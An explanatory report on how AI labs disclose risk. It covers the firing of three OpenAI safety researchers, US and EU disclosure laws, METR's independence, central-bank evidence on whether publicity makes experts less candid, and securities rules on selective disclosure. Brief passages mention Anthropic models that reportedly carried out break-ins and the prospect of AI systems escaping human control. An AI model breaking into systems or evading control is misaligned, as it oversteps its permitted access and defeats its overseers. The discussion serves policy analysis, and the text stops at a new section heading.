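According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI's first statement accused the three researchers of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, after the researchers published a letter, OpenAI wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust.

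The researchers described the dismissals very differently. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Also according to the letter, OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

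These accounts don't fully contradict each other. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something company rules didn't allow. OpenAI would then have been enforcing a confidentiality rule, as any company might. Or the company may have used a vague rule to punish someone for being too helpful. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders have no good way to decide between these explanations.

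Whichever explanation is right, the dismissals may have made other staff more cautious. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong doesn't know how to avoid it. Her safest course is to answer only what an evaluator asks and to send everything through a manager. The evaluator then learns mostly what the company has chosen to share, which outside review was supposed to prevent.

California's whistleblower protections help a lab employee only a little, because they don't cover what she tells a private evaluator such as METR. A lab that wants its staff to be frank could give them written rules, agreed with the evaluator, on what they may discuss. It could also promise not to punish good-faith mistakes in those conversations.

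### What the law makes public and what it keeps for officials

In California, New York and the European Union, some information about AI risk goes to the public and some only to officials. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's SB 53 closely. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
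|---|---|---|---|
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for new models | A safety framework | Summaries of the framework and of each model's risk report, where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| What goes only to officials | Reports of critical incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of the risk from internal use | Reports of critical incidents, within 72 hours | The full framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents |
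| What developers may remove from public documents | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar to California | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| False or misleading statements | A ban on material ones about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith | Similar to California | Fines under the AI Act for misleading answers to the European Commission's requests |

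The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California can also fine a company up to $1 million per violation. California exempts reports to officials from public records requests, so a journalist can't obtain them that way.

Officials receive the most information under the EU code, though the public may receive the least. A company that signs the code sends its full risk report to the Commission's AI Office but publishes a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. California's ban, in the last row of the table, applies to what a company tells anyone, including an interviewer, whereas the European fines apply to what it tells the Commission.

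None of these rules guarantees that an independent person will compare a public report with the full one. SB 53 requires a large developer to say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The EU code asks for independent evaluations, with exceptions for models that are as safe as ones already assessed and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. California requires developers to describe and justify their cuts, but it is less clear whether a cut that the law permits could still make the rest of a report unlawfully misleading, as in the example of the ten incidents.

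The ban on misleading statements also covers a company's claims about following its own framework, so it constrains the company less if the framework promises little. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the labs, complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework for compliance, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

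Officials don't always hear the less flattering version. Calvin also criticized a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins by its models were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Calvin, the company later walked this back, and Amodei conceded that it could have handled it better. Lawmakers without staff who can check such a claim are in much the same position as the public.

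The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, may bring in more people who can check. Anthropic says it includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a date mainly risks embarrassment.

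### What would make the public conclusion trustworthy

If most people can't see the evidence, they need good reasons to trust whoever has. First, the reviewer should be independent. Anthropic agrees that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, but critics doubt this is enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that hosts some lab staff. He writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

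METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't simply protect its friends. But it agreed in its May, October and November 2026 reviews that the risk was low, so it had not yet had to tell a company it had close ties with that its models were too dangerous. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR lacks a regulator's power. That is fair if the aim is to stop a lab, but a reviewer doesn't need that power to report that a public summary is misleading.

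A reviewer must also be free to publish disagreement. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. It didn't, but a right of veto makes every favorable review less convincing, because readers can't see blocked reviews. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up this right in the terms it announced on October 15, when it let six METR employees work in its offices with access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR can disclose that Anthropic required redactions and whether the missing information mattered.

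Finally, the company should mark each removal and give a reason for it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. That statement is more useful to a reader than a count of redactions. A lab could do better by labeling which cuts protect the public and which protect its business, and by having the reviewer confirm each label.

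Even a reviewer who met all these conditions would be asking the public to accept an expert's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants, by contrast, can certify a company's books because their profession agrees on how to keep them. Cotra argues that the field of safety evaluation can't develop standards while it relies on judgments that others can't inspect.

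Her objection applies more to training data and test results than to dangerous prompts, which few people need to see to improve a method. A lab could partly answer the objection by publishing removed passages once they no longer help an attacker or a competitor.

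## Does publicity make experts less candid? Evidence from central banks

METR could judge Anthropic's published conclusions because it had read the internal version and questioned staff. A stricter rule would require a lab to publish its internal argument, including who disagreed and why. But people who expect an audience might stop saying what they think. James Madison gave this reason for the secrecy of the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution.

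Central banks provide unusually good evidence on whether publicity makes experts less candid. A central bank sets a short-term interest rate to influence inflation and employment. Its words matter almost as much as the rate, because long-term interest rates, share prices and exchange rates depend on what investors expect it to do next. A committee of experts argues in private and then announces a decision. Some central banks have changed what they publish, and the dates of those changes are known, so researchers can compare how committee members talked before and after.

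### The transcripts nobody knew about

In the United States, the Federal Open Market Committee of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) sets the interest rate. It has 19 members when every seat is filled: seven governors and the presidents of the 12 regional Fed banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but first typed nearly word-for-word transcripts, which they kept.

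Most members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, learned in October 1993 that transcripts of their past meetings had been kept. Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to open up, partly because he was angry about leaks of sensitive information to the markets. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) quotes Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, telling Congress that year that the committee could not work well if members had to worry that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon become public. He feared that the record would turn into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

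The Fed nevertheless agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings. Members had expected this since late 1993. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said once they knew the transcripts would eventually be published.

Two members had found out some months before the rest, and a third later testified that he had known since 1989. If these three were already speaking more carefully, comparing the two periods slightly understates the effect of publicity.

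### Fewer objections to the chairman

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to record whether each member objected aloud to Greenspan's interest rate proposals. At each meeting Greenspan proposed a rate, the other members gave their views in turn, and then the committee voted. Members objected less often after 1993, even after the study accounted for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts.

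The votes provided a check because the Fed had published them both before and after 1993. The release of transcripts should not have affected them, and Meade and Stasavage found that it didn't. Members also became less likely to object to a proposal in the discussion and then vote for it. Anyone who did that after 1993 would eventually have had to explain it.

Objections were fairly rare even before the change. Meade (2005), who collected the data, found that over the whole period voting members disagreed with the proposed rate 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3%. Overall, about 15% of the 1,205 opinions she recorded were disagreements.

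*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) shows the size of the drop more clearly because it covers a longer period, with 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. It counts a member as disagreeing if he or she wanted an interest rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chairman's. Governors disagreed 29% of the time before the change. Afterwards, that figure fell by about 10 percentage points, or roughly a third. The figure for presidents fell by only about 4 points.

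Part of this drop may have happened because inflation was more stable after 1993 than in the 1970s and early 1980s, which left members less to argue about. Comparing governors with presidents avoids this problem, because both groups faced the same economy at the same meetings. But the comparison shows only that publicity affected governors more than presidents, not how much it affected either group.

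The committee's public votes had never been a good guide to its members' opinions. Over the whole period, 22% of the recommendations members voiced differed from the final decision, but only 7% of votes did. Members often argued for another rate and then voted with the chairman. They could vote for a rate they found merely acceptable, but an outsider who saw a unanimous result would probably have thought that everyone favored it.

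### Better prepared, less spontaneous

Publicity could change how experts behave in at least three ways. They might prepare more carefully, because outsiders will see how well they know the subject. Hansen and colleagues call this the discipline effect. They might also stay close to the group, to avoid being the only one who is wrong. Or, if they are confident in their own ability, they might exaggerate their differences from the group to look clever.

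To separate these effects, Hansen and colleagues counted the words, statements, questions and numbers in each member's contributions, and used software to sort the vocabulary into 40 topics. They studied the 19 people who were serving when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after. They analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. Members first described the economy, usually after weeks of preparation, and then discussed what to do about it, when they had to react to Greenspan's proposal on the spot.

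| Average change per member after the news | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | −10% (could be chance) | −15.7% |
| Questions | −2.5% (could be chance) | −29.4% |
| Numbers quoted | +53.2% | +44.6% |

Members gave longer speeches with more numbers, and they asked each other far fewer questions in the policy discussion. Greenspan's prediction was therefore partly right. But the researchers also used the topics each member raised to estimate how likely that member was to be dissenting, and on average this likelihood did not change. Their measure of dissent is less direct than Meade and Stasavage's, which relied on a reading of what each member had said about the proposal.

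These averages could mislead for other reasons too. After 1993 the Fed began to lightly edit the transcripts, which may have removed short interruptions. Monetary policy was also becoming more technical at the time, so members might have quoted more figures anyway.

Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with experienced ones in the same meetings. A newcomer has more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect her more. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, once said that a young president with "a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more gently.

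After the change, less experienced members increased their use of numbers in the economic discussion by 48% relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed. They also raised a wider range of topics. But in the policy discussion they spoke less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. So publicity made the same people better prepared for the economic discussion and more timid in the policy discussion.

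To compare these effects, the researchers looked at whose topics other members later took up. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially over Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. This seems plausible, but a newer member can be influential without being right. A colleague may take up her topic because she brought good evidence, or because she brought a lot of figures and he felt he had to respond.

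### Less candid advice can be better advice

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to measure the quality of the advice itself. In their model, each member has imperfect private information about whether the economy needs higher or lower rates, leans towards one or the other, and wants to look like an expert. The researchers fitted this model to members' real recommendations, then estimated how often members would have recommended the right policy if all their discussions had been secret, and if all had been public.

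Members gave better advice overall when they knew the public would read it. Their advice improved in recessions, although it got worse in booms. The overall improvement came mainly from members hiding their biases. The typical governor leaned towards low interest rates and the typical president towards high ones, and both moved towards the middle when their advice would be public.

This complicates Greenspan's argument. A governor who always wants lower rates but stops saying so because he would look biased has become less candid, but his advice has improved. Whether a committee loses anything when its members hold back depends on whether they are withholding information or prejudice.

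The finding relies on the model's estimate of which policy was right, because nobody can observe that directly. Meade and Stasavage were gloomier, suggesting that publicity may have let Greenspan's opinions dominate. They noted that some people blamed the credit crisis of the time on rates that had been too low for too long, but they didn't test whether more dissent would have changed rates.

Publicity also encouraged some members to speak to their own audiences. Regional presidents paid more attention to unemployment in their own regions once they knew their words would be made public. When regional unemployment rose from about three points below the national rate to about three points above it, the typical president went from wanting an interest rate 0.14 percentage points above the committee's decision to wanting one 0.14 points below it. There was no clear pattern of this kind while the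 discussions were secret. A lab researcher who knew that a transcript would be released might similarly tailor remarks to investors, or to friends who expect alarm.

### Private debate and public decision

Britain tried to get the benefits of both secrecy and publicity. In March 2014 Andrew Tyrie, who chaired a parliamentary committee, asked why the Bank of England, unlike the Fed, did not publish transcripts. The Bank asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to review its practices. *BoE reduces MPC rate meetings in procedure shake-up* (Jones, 2014) reports that Warsh judged the options against four aims: making sound decisions, explaining them well, being accountable for them, and leaving an accurate historical record.

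These aims conflict, because franker discussion produces a more embarrassing record. Warsh proposed dividing the meeting in two. On the first day, members of the rate-setting committee could think aloud, change their minds and float bad ideas. On the second, they would set out their positions and decide, and the Bank would publish a transcript of that day only. The policy took effect in March 2015, according to the LSE, where the political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey had produced evidence for the review.

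The public would have to wait eight years for each transcript, so the first batch was due in March 2023. The Bank had previously destroyed its recordings soon after each meeting, The Independent reported. But the Bank also decided to publish the minutes on the same day as the decision instead of two weeks later, so people would learn the committee's main reasons much sooner.

This is a sensible way to divide a meeting, since the public mainly needs a decision and honest reasons for it, not every idea that members briefly considered and dropped. But members may settle everything on the first day and read out speeches on the second. The transcript would then show the reasons they were willing to defend in public, which would still help the public hold them to account, but historians couldn't use it to learn how the committee had reached its decision.

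Something similar may have happened at the Fed, where Calomiris (2020) argues that members now negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Between 1957 and 2013, Reserve Bank presidents cast 241 dissenting votes and governors cast 208, but governors cast only 4 of the 76 dissents from 1994 to 2013. Governors work in the same building as the chairman, and Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan would visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

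Private visits of this kind can't explain everything that changed in 1993. Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the regional presidents, who had fewer chances to meet the chairman informally, and found stronger results. The Fed also roughly follows a federal openness law that would bar the whole committee from meeting in advance. But two members can still talk in an office, and publishing only formal meetings gives them a reason to do so.

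Publicity doesn't always produce unanimous votes. From mid-1998 into the early 2000s, members of the Bank of England's committee dissented in 17% of their votes, according to Meade, far more often than members of the Fed's committee did. Both banks published their votes, so the difference must come from something else, such as how much each committee valued a show of unity.

### When people rely too much on a public estimate

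Publicity can also cause problems for listeners, even when the speaker is honest. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) showed that an accurate but imperfect public statement can leave people worse informed because they give it too much weight.

Suppose regulators in many countries are each deciding how strictly to treat a new AI model. Each has her own private estimate of the risk, *x*, and all have heard the lab's public estimate, *y*. The public estimate has precision *a* and each private estimate has precision *b*, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Each regulator puts weight 1 − *r* on matching the true risk and weight *r* on matching the other regulators.

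If she cared only about the truth, she would give the public estimate a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*). But she knows that everyone else has heard it too, so it also helps her guess what they will do. Her best choice is therefore

(1 − *r*) × (her best estimate of the risk) + *r* × (her best guess of the others' average choice).

Now suppose that everyone gives weight *k* to her own private estimate and 1 − *k* to the public one. The errors in the private estimates cancel out across many regulators, so she expects the average choice to be *k* times the true risk plus (1 − *k*) times *y*. Her private estimate matters only through her best estimate of the risk, in which it has a weight of *b*/(*a* + *b*). In equilibrium, her own weight has to match everyone else's:

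*k* = (1 − *r* + *rk*) × *b*/(*a* + *b*), which gives *k* = *b*(1 − *r*)/(*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)).

She acts as if her private information were less precise than it is, by a factor of 1 − *r*. The average squared distance between her choice and the true risk is *k*²/*b* + (1 − *k*)²/*a*, or

(*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)²)/(*a* + *b*(1 − *r*))².

Morris and Shin use this to measure harm to society. They leave out the regulators' wish to match each other, because in their model someone else loses whatever one person gains by guessing the others correctly. The table shows the results when *b* = 16 and *r* = 0.75.

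| Precision of the public estimate (*a*) | Weight people give it | Weight that would be most accurate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no statement) | 0% | 0% | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 0.080 |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 0.083 |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 0.078 |
| 8 | 67% | 33% | 0.0625 |
| 16 | 80% | 50% | 0.0425 |

An unreliable public estimate is worse than silence. At *a* = 2, regulators give the lab's figure three times as much weight as they should, and the loss rises by a third. With the most accurate weights, the loss would have fallen to 0.056. The regulators are acting sensibly and already know exactly how unreliable the figure is, so a lab couldn't solve this problem just by publishing its margin of error.

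Morris and Shin thought this helped explain why central bankers choose their words so carefully. It can also be a reason to wait for better data. Australia, for example, switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were unsettling the markets.

### Why the result mostly favors disclosure

Svensson (2006), in a comment that was also called *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but pointed out how rarely the problem would arise. A little more public precision increases the loss only if

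*a* < *b*(2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*).

The right-hand side is largest when *r* = 0.75, where it equals *b*/8. More accurate public information can therefore do harm only when each person's private information is more than eight times as precise as the public information. The table uses *r* = 0.75, the worst case, and the loss still starts to fall once *a* passes 2. If people care more about the truth than about matching each other, so that *r* is below 0.5, better public information always helps.

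Svensson also showed that a public statement is better than silence if *a* is greater than *b*(2*r* − 1), which is 8 in the example. This threshold is always less than *b*, so a public estimate that is as good as a typical private one is better than none. Central banks easily meet the condition because they spend far more on studying the economy than any single investor does.

In a reply under the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions but noted that a public estimate can still need to be fairly precise to be better than silence. If *r* is 0.95, for instance, it has to be at least 90% as precise as a private one. They also pointed out that a central bank learns about the economy partly by watching markets, which are themselves watching the central bank. The more successfully it shapes what investors believe, the more it "will see merely its own reflection". If everyone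 shares the same mistake, a new public estimate built on that mistake can do more harm than a less precise one that avoids it.

AI labs could easily have this problem. If outside researchers base their views of the risk partly on what lab leaders say, then when a lab surveys those researchers, some of the opinions it collects will be its own. The lab may then conclude that independent experts agree with it.

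James and Lawler (2007) questioned Svensson's conclusion more directly. They let the central bank in the model act on its information as well as disclose it, and found that disclosure was then always undesirable. That argument is weaker for a lab, which can act on its information by delaying an AI model's release but can't set rules for its competitors or decide how a government should prepare. The people who do those things need the information too.

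Other assumptions favor disclosure. As Svensson mentions, some economists found that public information does more good when people's investments benefit one another, because acting together is then valuable. The original model assumes that society gains nothing when people match one another's actions. That seems wrong for regulators, since companies can exploit differences between national rules.

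For AI risk, then, the economic model mostly supports telling the public more. A lab usually knows far more about its own unreleased AI models than outsiders do, so its test results should easily pass Svensson's test. It has less of an advantage in forecasting extinction, but nobody else's forecast is likely to be eight times as precise as the lab's. The case for waiting is strongest when the lab has a hurried first result about an AI model that outside testers have already studied well. Even then, the economic model supports waiting or saying less, but not saying something the lab doesn't believe.

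One exception might appeal to labs. Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann, whom Svensson cites, found that giving public information to only some people can be best under certain conditions, because those who hear it then have less reason to expect everyone else to act on it. But the choice of who hears it first would have to be neutral, and a lab choosing its own listeners has an incentive to pick friendly ones.

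### Leaks and quiet conversations

Information can still get out of a closed meeting. Anna Cieslak, Adair Morse and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found that since 1994 investors in US shares had earned nearly all of their extra return over safe assets in alternate weeks, counting from the Fed's last meeting. The Fed made few public announcements in many of those weeks. The researchers argue that investors were learning about the Fed's thinking informally, for example through its conversations with journalists and the writers of market newsletters.

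The evidence for this is mainly the timing, which is weaker than a record of who told what to whom. Still, it fits what is known about how officials behave. A committee that doesn't want to surprise investors may feel obliged to do what they already expect. Members who disagree therefore each have a reason to steer those expectations, and one who is losing the argument inside the committee can try to win it by talking to a reporter.

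For most of its history, the European Central Bank was more secretive than the Fed. As late as 2014 it published neither minutes nor transcripts of its rate-setting meetings, and it planned to keep the minutes closed for 30 years. People still talked anonymously to the press about its policy discussions, and Michael Ehrmann and co-authors found that the resulting reports moved markets.

So when there is no official record, there is often an unofficial one, shaped by whoever chose to leak. Axios' reports on the AI labs, based on unnamed sources, are an example. An official summary of how many people objected, and why, would leave much less for anonymous sources to reveal.

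### How far AI labs resemble central banks

The case for letting central bankers talk in private depends partly on their being public officials. Congress set the Fed's goals of stable prices and as many jobs as possible, and the president and Senate choose its governors. An AI lab's leaders answer to owners and investors, and many of their staff hold shares. The public can at least hope that Fed governors speaking freely in private are arguing about how to serve it, while lab executives may be arguing about that or about how much a delay would cost them.

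The Fed also finds out fairly quickly when it is wrong. It publishes a target for inflation, the government reports actual inflation every month, and the committee meets about eight times a year. A member who keeps misjudging inflation will look bad when the transcripts appear, which gives her a reason to prepare. Labs get similar feedback on some questions, such as whether a safeguard will survive its first month in use, and publicity should improve their work on those. An estimate of a 10% chance of extinction can't be tested this way. No one could show that a researcher who gave that figure had been careless, so publicity would mainly encourage her to pick a number her audience likes.

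Privacy may also protect lab staff less than it protects central bankers. A Fed governor's full term is 14 years, and Greenspan could not dismiss a colleague for disagreeing with him. A lab can dismiss its researchers, and the executive who would do it may well be in the room. Excluding outsiders doesn't remove that pressure. A lawsuit has also exposed private notes from OpenAI, so careful employees may write internal messages as though strangers will read them.

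The delays that central banks use would be far too long for AI labs. With a five-year delay, the public would be reading in December 2026 about meetings from December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A six-month delay would be more useful, but people would guard their words more, since they would probably still be working with the colleagues they had criticized. Nobody has studied which delay between these would be best for a lab.

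The distinction between debating and deciding does carry over. Suppose that Ruth, the invented safety researcher, sits on a committee of 12 that decides whether to release a model. In the meeting, she and three others argue for waiting. The chairman wants to go ahead, and all 12 vote to release. The lab can reasonably keep the discussion private, so that Ruth is free to raise a worry she isn't sure about. But if it then announces that its safety committee approved the release unanimously, the announcement will be true but will mislead people, as the Fed's votes did. The lab could avoid this without publishing the discussion by adding that four members had argued for a delay and giving their reasons.

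## What securities law does when companies favour some listeners

Investors who learned the Fed's thinking in private conversations could trade on it before others knew. American companies used to give favored investors the same advantage, for example by warning an analyst of poor profits a few days before telling the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, restricted this practice in 2000 with Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"). Researchers have since studied the rule's effects.

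In *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the SEC gave two main reasons for restricting selective disclosure. Investors who see a share price jump and only later learn why may lose trust in the market. Executives could also use information to reward favourable analysts. The SEC had seen reports of companies excluding analysts from calls and meetings for publishing negative views, which gave other analysts a reason to write favourably. A lab could likewise withhold early access from reporters and testers who criticise it.

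### What Regulation FD requires

The rule applies when a senior official of a listed company, or an employee who regularly deals with investors, gives material unpublished information to a market professional or to a shareholder who is likely to trade on it. The company must then make the information public. Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would very probably think it important.

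Suppose a listed AI lab's finance chief tells a fund manager on a Friday evening that a failed safety test will delay the next model. If she knew that this was important and unpublished, the lab had to announce it publicly at the same time. If she let it slip by mistake, the lab must publish it promptly once a senior official realizes what happened. The SEC's *Regulation FD* (2000) defines "promptly" as within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later, so the lab could wait until Monday morning, before trading opens.

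Company officials can't get around the rule by hinting. Telling an analyst that profits will be about what she expects probably breaks it, because she now knows there will be no surprise. They also can't split an important fact into harmless-looking pieces. But they may give her a minor detail, even if she combines it with others into what investors call a mosaic and works out something important.

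The table applies the current text, the eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, to a listed lab.

| Whom the lab tells | Must it also tell the public? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A fund manager or stock analyst | Yes | They trade, or advise people who do |
| A shareholder who is likely to trade on the news | Yes | She would profit at other investors' expense |
| Its lawyer, accountant or investment banker | No | They owe the lab a duty of trust |
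| Anyone who expressly agrees to keep the news confidential | No | Trading on it could be insider trading |
| A reporter, a regulator or an evaluator such as METR | No | The rule covers only investors and market professionals |

There is also an exception for most official communications during a share offering, which other laws govern.

Regulation FD would let a listed lab show METR its full risk report and publish a shorter one. In 2000 the SEC also exempted credit rating agencies from the rule, because their confidential work led to public ratings. METR's published reviews serve a similar purpose. But in 2010 Congress made the SEC remove the exemption, after the agencies had given top ratings to mortgage investments that collapsed. The firms selling those investments had paid for the ratings, so the agencies had a reason to rate them highly.

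Shareholders can't sue a company just for breaching Regulation FD. The SEC can, but it has to show that officials knew the information was material and unpublished, or were reckless in not knowing. The SEC included these limits because many companies and lawyers warned that fear of lawsuits would stop executives from talking to investors at all.

### Did companies say less?

The early evidence was mostly reassuring. In 2003 Frank Heflin, K. R. Subramanyam and Yuan Zhang compared company profit announcements from before and after the rule. Under the rule, share prices just before an announcement were closer to their level afterwards, so investors seemed to know at least as much as before. Analysts' forecasts were no less accurate, and companies published more forecasts. Also in 2003, Warren Bailey and colleagues found that companies disclosed more publicly, but only about the current quarter's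 profits, and that analysts disagreed with each other more.

*SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* (Gomes, Gorton and Madureira, 2004) found that small companies did worse under the regulation. It used quarterly data from 1997 to 2002 on companies listed in New York and on NASDAQ, divided by size. According to the NBER's summary, *SEC Regulation FD Raises the Cost of Capital for Small Firms*, small companies lost 17% of the analysts who followed them, while large ones gained 7%. Large companies became almost twice as likely to announce earnings news voluntarily, but small ones hardly changed. Analysts' forecasts for small companies became less accurate, and these companies' share prices moved more when they reported earnings.

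The small companies in the study had an average market value of $71 million, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Enhanced Stock Disclosure Rules Have Raised Costs for Small Firms*. When companies lost analyst coverage, investors knew less about the shares and demanded a return about 1.38 percentage points a year higher, according to the magazine *CFO*. For a company of average size, that comes to roughly $1 million a year.

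However, the collapse of technology stocks and the Enron scandal also affected share prices after October 2000, so changes after that date may not be due to the rule. In *Regulation Fair Disclosure and the Cost of Equity Capital*, Chen, Dhaliwal and Xie (2009) therefore also studied foreign companies listed in the United States, which the rule exempts. The return that investors demanded fell for medium and large American companies and didn't change significantly for small ones. It hardly fell for the foreign companies, but there was some evidence that it fell for similar American ones. The comparison with foreign companies makes the rule a more likely cause of the fall, while the result for small companies makes the high cost that Gomes and colleagues found for them less certain.

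In *Regulation FD*, a 2013 review of the research, Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson concluded that the average company's investors were no worse informed, but that the market got less information about small or high-technology companies. Gomes and colleagues had similarly found more harm at companies with complex information to convey, perhaps because such information is easier to explain in conversation than in a press release.

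Frontier labs are as big as the companies that coped well with the securities rule, but they have to explain information as complicated as any held by the companies that didn't. A similar rule for risk information would probably lead labs to publish more, but it might also lead them to stop sharing whatever they found hard to put in writing.

### Why investors still want private meetings

Executives can still meet investors privately as long as they reveal nothing material. Park and Soltes (2017) cite a survey in which 70% of companies gave investors private access to senior executives. These meetings take time, so investors presumably get something from them.

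Solomon and Soltes (2015), in *What Are We Meeting For?*, obtained one company's records of every one-on-one meeting between its senior managers and investors. Mullett (2013), in *Do Private Meetings with Investors Undermine Fair Disclosure?*, describes an earlier draft and reports that the records covered more than 900 meetings over six years. The same investors traded better in periods when they met the managers than in periods when they did not, so general skill did not seem to explain the difference. They bought before the share price did well and sold before it did badly. Hedge funds gained the most.

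This is only one company, and the trading records can't show what anyone said. Managers may have broken the rule, or investors may have legally pieced together minor facts. Investors may also have noticed which questions made a manager uncomfortable. *The Benefits of Access* (2024) suggests how seriously investors take such meetings. It draws on nine years of internal records from Aberdeen Standard Investments, a British asset manager whose staff rated the quality of more than 4,700 meetings and recorded whether to buy, hold or sell the shares.

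A lab could likewise favour some listeners even if it gives everyone the same conclusion about risk. An investor who hears an executive hesitate over the word "low" learns something that a reader of the published report does not.

### When silence becomes a half-truth

Regulation FD governs who hears a fact, but not whether a company must reveal it at all. For that, investors often turn to Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against fraud. Part (b) forbids making false statements about material facts or leaving out a material fact needed to keep a statement from misleading people.

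The Supreme Court decided the scope of this principle in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), where Justice Sotomayor distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. One of Macquarie's subsidiaries stored high-sulfur fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would sharply limit sulfur in ships' fuel from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its shares fell 41%.

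Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose a known threat to its business, and that failing to do so was fraud. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that silence alone doesn't violate Rule 10b-5(b), even when another rule requires the company to speak. An investor has to identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. The justices didn't decide how to tell when an omission makes a statement misleading, which is usually the hardest question.

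Suppose a listed lab's new model fails two of its ten safety tests. Investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) if the lab says nothing about the tests, but they may have a case if it announces that the model "passed eight demanding safety tests". Like SB 53's ban on misleading statements, the rule can therefore make it legally safer for a lab to say nothing than to disclose only part of what it knows.

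A company takes a greater legal risk by staying silent when it first sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue if the registration statement omits a required material fact. The required disclosures include the main risks of the investment. Justice Sotomayor contrasted Section 11 with Rule 10b-5(b) on omissions.

A warning can be a half-truth if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook told investors in early 2017 that its business could suffer if outsiders misused its users' data. Shareholders sued, alleging that Facebook already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. An appeals court let their case continue in 2023, and the Supreme Court agreed to review it but dismissed the appeal without a ruling. A lab that warns that its models "could" escape human control takes a similar legal risk if some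 already have.

### ExxonMobil's two carbon costs

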